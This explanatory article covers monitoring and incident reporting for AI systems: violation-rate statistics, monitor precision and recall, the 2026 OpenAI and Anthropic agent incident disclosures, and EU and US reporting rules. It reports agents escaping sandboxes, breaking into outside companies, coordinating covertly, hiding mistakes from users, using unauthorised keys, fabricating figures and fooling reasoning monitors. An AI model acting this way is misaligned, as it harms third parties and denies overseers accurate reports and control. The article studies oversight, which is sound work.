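# Continuous compliance monitoring and incident reporting for AI systems

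## Incident reports, violation rates and alerts

Compliance monitoring of an AI system means continuously measuring how often the system, once in use, breaks rules set by its developer or a regulator. Incident reporting means writing up individual events that went wrong and sending the reports to a safety team, a government agency or a public database so that someone can act on them. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine relied on incident reports long before AI companies did. European AI law requires both. Its term for the continuous part is post-market monitoring, which means the provider's planned collection of data on how a system performs after it goes into use.

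An incident here is a single event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions and finds that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes "near harm" events, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts only harm that occurred. Most laws use even narrower definitions. There is also no agreement on whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a single bug in a coding assistant deletes the wrong file for 400 customers, the yearly total rises by 1 or by 400, depending on who keeps the list.

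### One event or many

An incident report describes what happened in one case and, ideally, why. Useful reports are long. AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. For incidents involving these agents, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that reports include activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools it had. Public databases hold none of these, because they depend on press coverage and voluntary submissions. Usually only the developer has the logs.

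A violation rate is the share of sessions, outputs or actions that break a stated rule, and the compliance rate is one minus that share. The denominator is the amount of use over which someone counts the violations. Forty violations in 2 million sessions make a violation rate of 0.002% and a compliance rate of 99.998%. These rates don't show what caused the violations, and they show little about severity unless the rule is narrow. All forty could be trivial, or one could be a disaster. Even a thorough report on that disaster would not show how often similar ones happen.

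### The denominator problem

Incident counts, which people often use to look for trends, can rise even if the system has not become more likely to misbehave. Suppose a developer logged 50 incidents last year and 100 this year. The system may have become twice as likely to misbehave, but customers may instead have run twice as many sessions, or the developer may have improved its detection and now find 80% of incidents rather than 40%.

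In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these factors for conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. They also estimated the number of such failures from usage figures and from percentages that OpenAI had published. This estimate rose by a factor of about 1.7, from about 2.4 million conversations to 4 million. The number of conversations in which a failure could have happened roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. The estimated rate of failure per conversation therefore fell to a little over half its earlier level, while the number of harmful conversations grew by more than a million.

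This estimate is uncertain, partly because it applies ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot. When Mengesha and colleagues modelled the uncertainty, they found only a 58.6% probability for the interpretation "more exposure, less harm per use". The estimate is still a much better basis for a judgement than a comparison of two entries with twelve.

Drug regulators have the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Its *Drug Adverse Event Overview* explains that common drugs may attract more reports because more people take them, that rising totals probably reflect better reporting, and that the reports cannot be used to estimate how often a side effect occurs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, similarly warns that vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible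 in it and that safeguards that worked are seldom reported. Publicity also distorts counts. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, public attention brings in more reports, but individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that partly corrects incident counts. The model divides the counts by proxies for usage, adjusts for the days or months between an event and its report, and uses Google search interest to distinguish a real rise in risk from a burst of publicity. Its accuracy is limited by the quality of the proxies.

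Even with a good denominator, two rates may not be comparable. California long required companies that test self-driving cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the automated system. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that companies choose different vehicles, routes and conditions, so disengagements per mile depend on the streets as well as the car. A company could halve its rate by moving to quieter roads. Similarly, an AI system's violation rate could fall because many new customers made easy requests.

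### Leading and lagging indicators

The number of serious incidents is a lagging indicator because it measures harm that has already occurred. A leading indicator changes before harm occurs. One candidate for AI agents is the rate of minor scope violations, such as opening a folder the task did not require.

Leading indicators are attractive partly because they provide more data. If an agent causes one serious incident a month on average, chance alone will produce two or more in about one month in four, so a manager learns very little from seeing two. If the same agent's minor scope violations jump from their usual 500 a month to 1,000 with no change in use, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the developer can detect the change without waiting for someone to be hurt.

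Using minor events to prevent serious ones requires evidence that the two are related. An agent might open stray folders because it searches clumsily but delete databases for an unrelated reason, in which case improving its searches would not prevent the deletions. Lin and colleagues make the same point about disengagements, which need an established link to crashes before a low rate counts as evidence of safety. Near misses are a more natural choice, since by definition they came close to harm. Sidhu and colleagues report that mature high-risk industries collect near misses as part of their detection systems and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

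Some early signs can't be traced to an individual event. Suppose a tutoring assistant begins to mark essays slightly more generously. A teacher who reads any one essay would find its mark defensible, but the average over 10,000 essays has risen. This is a distributional signal, meaning a shift in the distribution of outputs, or of users' reactions to them, with no single output at fault. (The average can also stay the same while the spread widens, if harsher and kinder marks cancel out.) Detecting such a shift requires an earlier baseline and a lot of data. If users complained about 2.0% of 10,000 conversations last month and 2.6% of 10,000 this month, the gap is nearly three standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. In samples of 500, the same percentages are 10 complaints and 13, a difference which chance could easily produce. Even a real shift may come from a change in the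 users, for example if exam season has brought in more anxious students.

### What an alert is worth

People cannot read every session of a popular AI product, so developers use monitors, which are classifiers or other AI models that review a system's behaviour and flag suspected violations. A monitor's coverage is the share of the system's use that it reviews. Its recall is the share of true violations that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are true violations.

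When violations are rare, a monitor can have high recall but very low precision. If 1 in 100,000 sessions contains a violation, 10 million sessions contain 100 of them. A monitor that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions produces 99 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so about 1 alert in 100 is real. At five minutes per alert, reviewers would spend about 840 hours finding the 99 violations.

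Raising recall to 100% adds only one true alert in this example, while cutting the false flags tenfold, to 0.01% of good sessions, raises precision from 1% to about 9%. The example also shows why nobody should publish the raw flag rate as a violation rate, because the monitor flagged 0.1% of sessions when only 0.001% were bad. To calculate the violation rate, the developer has to multiply the number of flags by the precision, then divide by the recall and the number of sessions.

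An alert threshold is the value of a measure at which a person is notified or an automatic action follows. A lower threshold catches more problems but also produces more false or unimportant alerts. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running online services, gives the example of a service that is allowed to fail on 0.1% of requests over 30 days and alerts an engineer whenever failures reach 0.1% over ten minutes. The engineer could receive 144 alerts a day and act on none of them, and the service would still meet its monthly target. Reviewers who work under such conditions develop alert fatigue, which means they ignore alerts or respond late because most prove false or unimportant. Even if the monitor's own recall is 99%, the combined recall of the monitor and its reviewers is then lower, and safety depends on the combined recall.

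Automated monitors can also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. A developer that relied only on its monitors would have recorded those cases late or not at all.

When violations are common and individually minor, an organisation may decide not to follow up every one. It can instead set a failure budget, which is the number of violations it tolerates in a period before it takes an action agreed in advance. Google's original term is error budget. The burn rate is the rate at which the organisation uses up the budget, divided by the planned rate.

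### What a clean record proves

If a system fails in one of every 5,000 sessions on average, a monitor will more often than not find zero violations in 3,000 sessions. A clean record of that length therefore doesn't show that the violation rate is zero.

A short derivation gives the most that a clean record can support. Let *p* be the true violation rate and suppose the sessions are independent. The chance of no violation in one session is 1 − *p*, and in *n* sessions it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

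(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if no violations occur in n sessions, the violation rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. No violations in 3,000 sessions therefore means a rate below about 1 in 1,000. The rule closely approximates the exact formula, which *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses. For bounds of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the exact formula requires 29, 299 and 2,995 trials without a violation, while the rule gives 30, 300 and 3,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged fellow surgeons to use the rule when they reported operations with no complications.

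The upper bound can be correct but too high to be useful. In *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) describe a hypothetical drug trial with 3,000 patient-years of follow-up and no cases of liver failure. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk of 1 in 1,000 per year. If the background rate of liver failure is 1 in 100,000 people per year, the trial has ruled out only increases of more than a hundredfold. An AI developer who wants to show a violation rate below 1 in a million needs 3 million sessions without a violation.

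All this assumes that the developer would have noticed a violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, tells readers who meet a claim of "zero events" to ask how thorough the detection was as well as how many patients took part. The correction is simple. If a monitor has recall *r*, a session produces a detected violation with probability *rp*. A record with no confirmed violation therefore bounds *rp* at 3/*n*, and the bound on the true rate becomes

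*p* ≈ 3/(*rn*)

With recall of 50%, the 3,000 clean sessions support a bound of 1 in 500, and with recall of 10%, only 1 in 100. Poor coverage also weakens the bound, because *n* counts only sessions that the monitor saw. The main weakness is the estimate of recall, *r*. Developers can measure recall on kinds of violation they already know about, but for a kind nobody has thought of, it may be close to zero, in which case the clean record provides no useful bound on how often that kind occurs.

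Sessions may also not be independent. If one customer runs the same task every morning, 3,000 of those sessions provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. The problem can be worse in testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes seriously the possibility that a model that recognises a test may adopt one policy of good behaviour throughout, so that thousands of clean answers reflect a single choice.

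Kaur also works out when a clean record is stronger evidence than one observed failure, using a test of 520 prompts that has to distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate. If the given rate is 1 in 100, a clean run provides about 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. The two provide equal evidence at roughly 1 in 750. At 1 in 100,000, the single harmful output provides about 266 times as much evidence as the clean run, because 520 clean answers would be expected at either rate. For the rarest and worst behaviours, a long run of good results from a test of ordinary size is therefore nearly worthless as evidence, and a developer can learn most from the one case that went wrong.

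## The 2026 incident disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Both companies later published long reports on the incidents. Outsiders can learn a lot from these reports about why the agents misbehaved, but very little about how often agents do so, even though several of the numbers now being quoted look like rates.

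### The Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out of the sandboxes, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents broke in mainly to look for answers to the test. One unreleased research model was behind most of the activity. Agents that OpenAI had set to work separately were coordinating through an improvised message board.

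OpenAI's account includes details that an incident count could not provide. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the breach. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some took greater risks the more they reasoned. It is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken.

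OpenAI also had a warning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. That was already an incident, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not know about the board. They fixed the security problems they knew of, and testing resumed. Within days the agents had a new board, and by 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

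After the breach, OpenAI re-examined a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that as the run progressed, agents more often probed systems outside their task and more often shared data with each other without permission. Both increases could have served as leading indicators if OpenAI had noticed them in time.

This finding is weaker than it looks. OpenAI had used its knowledge of the breach to improve its monitor's recall on these behaviours, so the monitor it had in May might have found much less. It also chose a run it already knew had ended badly. Without the same curves for runs that caused no incident, outsiders can't tell how many false alarms an alert on these rates would have produced. OpenAI also did not run its existing monitors on the July tests, where monitoring mattered most.

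### The German wiki

An earlier incident had no victim like Hugging Face, which noticed its intruders and had good reason to publicise them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Someone had deleted the agents' pages, and the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history.

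The researchers published their report on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it. OpenAI officials had known about the posts and chosen not to disclose them, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI's reasons were that the activity was not a security incident and that it resembled behaviour the company had reported before.

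Each reason makes some sense, because a security team looks for breaches and a research team looks for new findings, so thousands of agent posts on an abandoned website could easily fall outside both teams' criteria. OpenAI's broader defence was that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting such cases. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed a European code with deadlines for reporting serious incidents, though those reports go to regulators, not the public. The company conceded on X that it was "past time" to define standards, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

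As with the wiki, OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public, according to CNA. These included an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Outsiders can find such cases because the agents left traces on someone else's website. They cannot find misbehaviour that stayed inside a developer's own network this way, so before September the public heard of it only when the developer chose to publish it.

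### OpenAI's framework of 16 September

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with six incident reports. The company defines misalignment as behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. This definition covers much more than security breaches, and would clearly include the wiki posts.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Investigators assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether the event affected anyone outside the company and whether OpenAI should publish it. The employee who flagged the case can request publication but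 can't require it.

OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs little further work, and within twelve if it needs a minor technical review. It has set no deadline for complex cases, which may require a broader safety review or a warning to a third party. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach would have gone through this slower process. The deadlines therefore don't cover the kind of event that outsiders would most want to hear about quickly.

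IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) summarises the first reports. OpenAI found 27 cases in which an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions, including some to disregard its normal constraints, into the summaries it used to continue long tasks. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many instances of the model wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes from the user. Another model, answering a routine question about earnings in a California county, used an access key without authorisation and made up the figures when it still couldn't get them.

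In the other three cases, models put files or messages where they should not have. One model had the correct answer to a question about lakes but uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. Models in separate training samples exchanged messages through an internal software repository. In the last case, OpenAI had told a group of agents to use only local files, but they shared files through a public file-hosting site.

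OpenAI took much longer to publish these reports than its new targets allow. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates of 25 May for the invented earnings figures and the lake citation, 9 July for the hidden mistakes and 9 August for the 27 summaries. OpenAI therefore published the reports between five and sixteen weeks after discovering the incidents. It also took about seven months to notice the lake citation, if that is the citation upload that The Indian Express dates to October 2025.

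When selecting cases to publish, OpenAI prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. This is a sensible way to choose cases for other researchers to learn from, but it makes the number of published reports depend more on novelty than on frequency. A familiar failure that happens every day might be reported only once. One of OpenAI's reasons for staying quiet about the wiki episode was that the behaviour was not new. Under the new rules, the same reason could still keep a similar case unpublished, unless the staff involved judged 17,000 posts to be a meaningful change.

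OpenAI acknowledges this limit. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models". CNA adds that OpenAI called them an initial set that did not reflect the full range or severity of cases. Calculating a rate from the 27 summaries would also require the number of summaries OpenAI checked and the recall of its check.

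OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. An easy improvement would be to publish, alongside the reports, how many cases employees flagged and how many OpenAI investigated. These counts wouldn't give a violation rate, but they would show how selective the process is.

### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

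Anthropic published the number of transcripts it searched for incidents. A transcript records a model's reasoning and actions during a piece of work. In Anthropic's first search, an AI agent examined about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July.

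In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. About seven months had passed before anyone at the company knew of it.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and others from many evaluations, training environments and subagents (agents that do part of a task for another agent). An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents again and no other case of similar or worse severity.

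All four incidents occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

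Anthropic's four incidents in 481 million transcripts work out to about 1 in 120 million, but this is not Claude's violation rate in ordinary use, because the transcripts came from tests, training and subagent logs rather than a sample of customers' sessions. In 98% of them, the initial scan found no sign of internet access that warranted further review. A model without internet access can't attack an outside company, so transcripts without it lower the calculated rate without adding any opportunity for this kind of failure.

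The result changes enormously with the choice of denominator:

| What one counts | Out of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |
| 3 incidents | 141,000 cyber-test transcripts with possible internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| The 6 runs behind those 3 incidents | The same 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 23,500 |
| Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 | Simulated replications of its incident | About 80% |

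The second and third rows differ because one incident consisted of four separate runs that attacked the same target. The last row comes from a simulation Anthropic built after the events, in which the task had no solution within its stated scope. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions in roughly 30% of runs. Anthropic says it is unsure how worrying this is, because it doesn't know how well the simulation represents real conditions.

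None of these figures can be converted into a rate for customers. The test conditions probably made attacks more likely than in ordinary use, since the tasks called for hacking and the usual safeguards were off. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach, adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. However, the figure of 1 in 120 million also counts millions of transcripts without internet access, which lowers it. Determining which effect is larger would require measuring real use, which both companies do separately through routine monitoring.

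The numerator is also uncertain. Anthropic reported no further case "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones. The initial scan also looked only for signs of internet access, so it would have missed misbehaviour that stayed inside the company's own systems.

The search's recall is also uncertain. The first search missed a relevant set of transcripts altogether. The wider search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search with recall *r* would find all four with probability *r*⁴, which equals 5% when *r* is about 0.47. The result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a search that misses half of such incidents. Even this bound assumes that the four are typical of the incidents Anthropic was looking for, and they may well be easier to find than the ones it still doesn't know about.

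Using Claude as the reviewer also carries a risk. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was taking place. The wider search did catch that transcript, but it might have missed a similar one that Anthropic had not already studied.

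### What a single transcript can show

In July, Anthropic described its three original incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the systems it attacked were simulated. By September, after studying the incidents closely, the company had changed its mind. It now thinks that the models interpreted the evidence with a bias towards continuing and were reckless about possible harm. It also says that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

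The change came partly from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a point in the original transcript, sometimes with altered evidence, and see what it does. When they gave Mythos 5 stronger hints that its environment was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the exercise allowed this. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. The two models might therefore need different remedies, although a catalogue of incidents would probably list both cases as unauthorised access.

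Resampling also shows how much a single outcome can depend on chance. In the third incident, an internal research model realised that it was attacking real systems and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the same run repeatedly, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs. An incident report covering only the original run would have made the model look fairly safe. A developer that has kept the transcript can use resampling to estimate how often the model behaves a certain way in that specific situation, even if it does not know how often the situation comes up.

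Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Without such access, the developer decides which transcripts to search and how severe an event must be to count.

### "Tens of thousands" of incidents

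On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported a much higher figure than the count of four. Her article for the news site Axios, *Scoop*, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken problematic steps. Her unnamed sources said the total could grow well beyond that.

This figure uses a broad definition that covers any step outside evaluators would consider problematic, including attempts to bypass safeguards or escape a sandbox. It combines events from real use with events from internal tests, including some tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. It also includes failed attempts, some of which are evidence that a safeguard worked. Most of the events are not known to have caused real-world harm, but Mills also describes recent disclosures about OpenAI's agents that involved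 real victims, including the leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users and a breach of an Australian government website.

Mills presents the figure alongside a percentage from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the company's tests of the model. The model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Her sources said that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage can produce tens of thousands of incidents. At 1.5%, a company would reach 10,000 incidents after about 670,000 runs, so the claim is arithmetically possible.

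But the 1.5% comes from adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve the task without escaping, so it would be wrong to apply it to every test run. If a company carries out 500,000 runs and 1% of them are tasks of this kind, a rate of 1.5% on those 5,000 runs gives 75 attempted escapes, not 7,500. The larger total also covers many behaviours besides sandbox escapes, at more than one company, so the percentage can't be used to confirm or refute that total.

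The figure of tens of thousands is also consistent with Anthropic's much smaller count. Anthropic was looking for cases as severe as four break-ins at real organisations, while Mills's sources were counting almost anything an evaluator might object to. The sources gave no exact total, but a hypothetical 50,000 minor events across 481 million transcripts would be a rate of about 1 in 10,000. That could be a low rate, even though it would leave people with a lot of transcripts to read.

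Mills's report is good evidence that misbehaviour in testing is too common for staff to investigate every case by hand. The risk to an ordinary customer is hard to estimate from it, because nobody has published how many of the cases came from tests rather than real use, or how many of the attempts succeeded.

### What prompted the training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. By 26 August it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. It used the pause to strengthen the security of its research systems. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

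OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face breach and the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model as reasons for tighter controls. It thought Astra might reach a critical level in cybersecurity. The Substack commentator thezvi similarly interpreted the company's forceful reaction as partly a response to the incident and partly a response to its models' growing capabilities.

The September pause followed the series of disclosures that Mills describes. It applied to training on OpenAI's most capable models, and a spokesperson told her that the company would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards and better alignment in place. OpenAI did not name a violation rate that had triggered either pause. The rising rates in the earlier training run can't have been a pre-agreed trigger, because OpenAI identified them only in retrospect.

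When an agent has broken into a real company, it is defensible to stop without first estimating how often such failures occur. Kaur's calculation showed that, for rare and severe behaviour, one observed failure can be far stronger evidence than hundreds of clean results. Waiting for a second or third breach to estimate a trend would be reckless. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for individual alerts, under which staff who receive one of a monitor's most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

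Restarting is harder to justify without some evidence that the behaviour has become rarer, even if the new safeguards look convincing. That evidence needs to come from tests whose difficulty and recall OpenAI has stated in advance. In September, OpenAI made restarting conditional on its own confidence, which people outside the company cannot check.

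## What AI laws require: incident reports and post-market monitoring

Several laws now require AI developers to share some of the evidence outsiders would need to judge their safeguards, mostly through reports of individual events that cross a high threshold of harm. The European Union's AI Act also requires continuous monitoring, but that requirement has not yet taken effect.

### Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act

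Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out post-market monitoring, even if nothing goes wrong. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or triages emergency patients, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) summarises the duty as ongoing surveillance, collection of performance data and updated technical documentation.

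Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues list deadlines of 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

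Suppose triage software ranks a heart attack as minor and a nurse corrects the mistake in time. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires no report, because the patient was not harmed. The error should still appear in the performance data that the software's provider collects under Article 72.

Reporting also depends on monitoring. The deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider with poor monitoring can report late, or never, without missing one. On 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic took 72 days to notice, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and told the police in early October. The tip probably fell outside Article 73, but a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery would have allowed the whole delay.

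In practice, Articles 72 and 73 do not bind anyone yet, because they cover only high-risk systems and most duties for those systems have been postponed. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of those duties were due to begin. They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

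A separate rule, Article 55 of the Act, already covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, it has required their providers to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. They are the same 2, 10 and 15 days as in Article 73, plus a 5-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

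### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, meaning the largest general-purpose models. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
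2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

The threshold for "catastrophic" is very high. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with SB 53, refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Only the fourth kind of incident can occur before anyone is harmed. Developers have 15 days to report to the California Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

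New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version defined incidents in terms of the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion of damage, but the final version adopts California's definition. Companies therefore do not have to classify the same event under two tests, but any gap in California's definition now exists in New York too. The reporting deadline is 72 hours, shorter than California's, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement when she signed the Act.

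In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise the RAISE Act for determining which models it covers by the resources used to train them. An agent's risk also depends on its tools, its autonomy and where it is deployed. If a business builds an agent on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the model's developer may never see what goes wrong. They therefore want reporting duties to cover companies that deploy models as well as those that train them.

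### The federal arrangements of October 2026

President Trump established a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. (His administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its recommendations are due by 1 February 2027.

The task force soon had a case to deal with. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department did not process any of them.

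The task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, calling this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. However, UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that Axios, which broke the story, mentioned no sanctions for companies that fail to comply and no way of checking whether they do. About a week later, Clayton was still treating mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, so the earlier demand probably has little legal force of its own. The task force has asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a reporting process.

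On 16 October the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists some of them. Developers should restrict what agents can access, plant canaries (decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds), and set shutdown policies that also cover monitor failures. After an incident, they should check that monitoring, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents.

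The practices introduce the term "SI control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the operator's means of oversight. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies ask companies to meet their legal reporting duties first and then to share both kinds of event voluntarily with NIST and the NSA.

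National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that "uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker directed. A file leak therefore counts as a control incident if the agent acted unprompted, but not if it followed instructions someone hid in a web page. The distinction helps researchers who study misalignment, though it may matter little to the file's owner. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will update its general guidance on incident response to cover more of these cases, and may add a section on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

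| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
| EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | In force |
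| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | California's definition | 72 hours | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incidents and near-misses | None | Voluntary |

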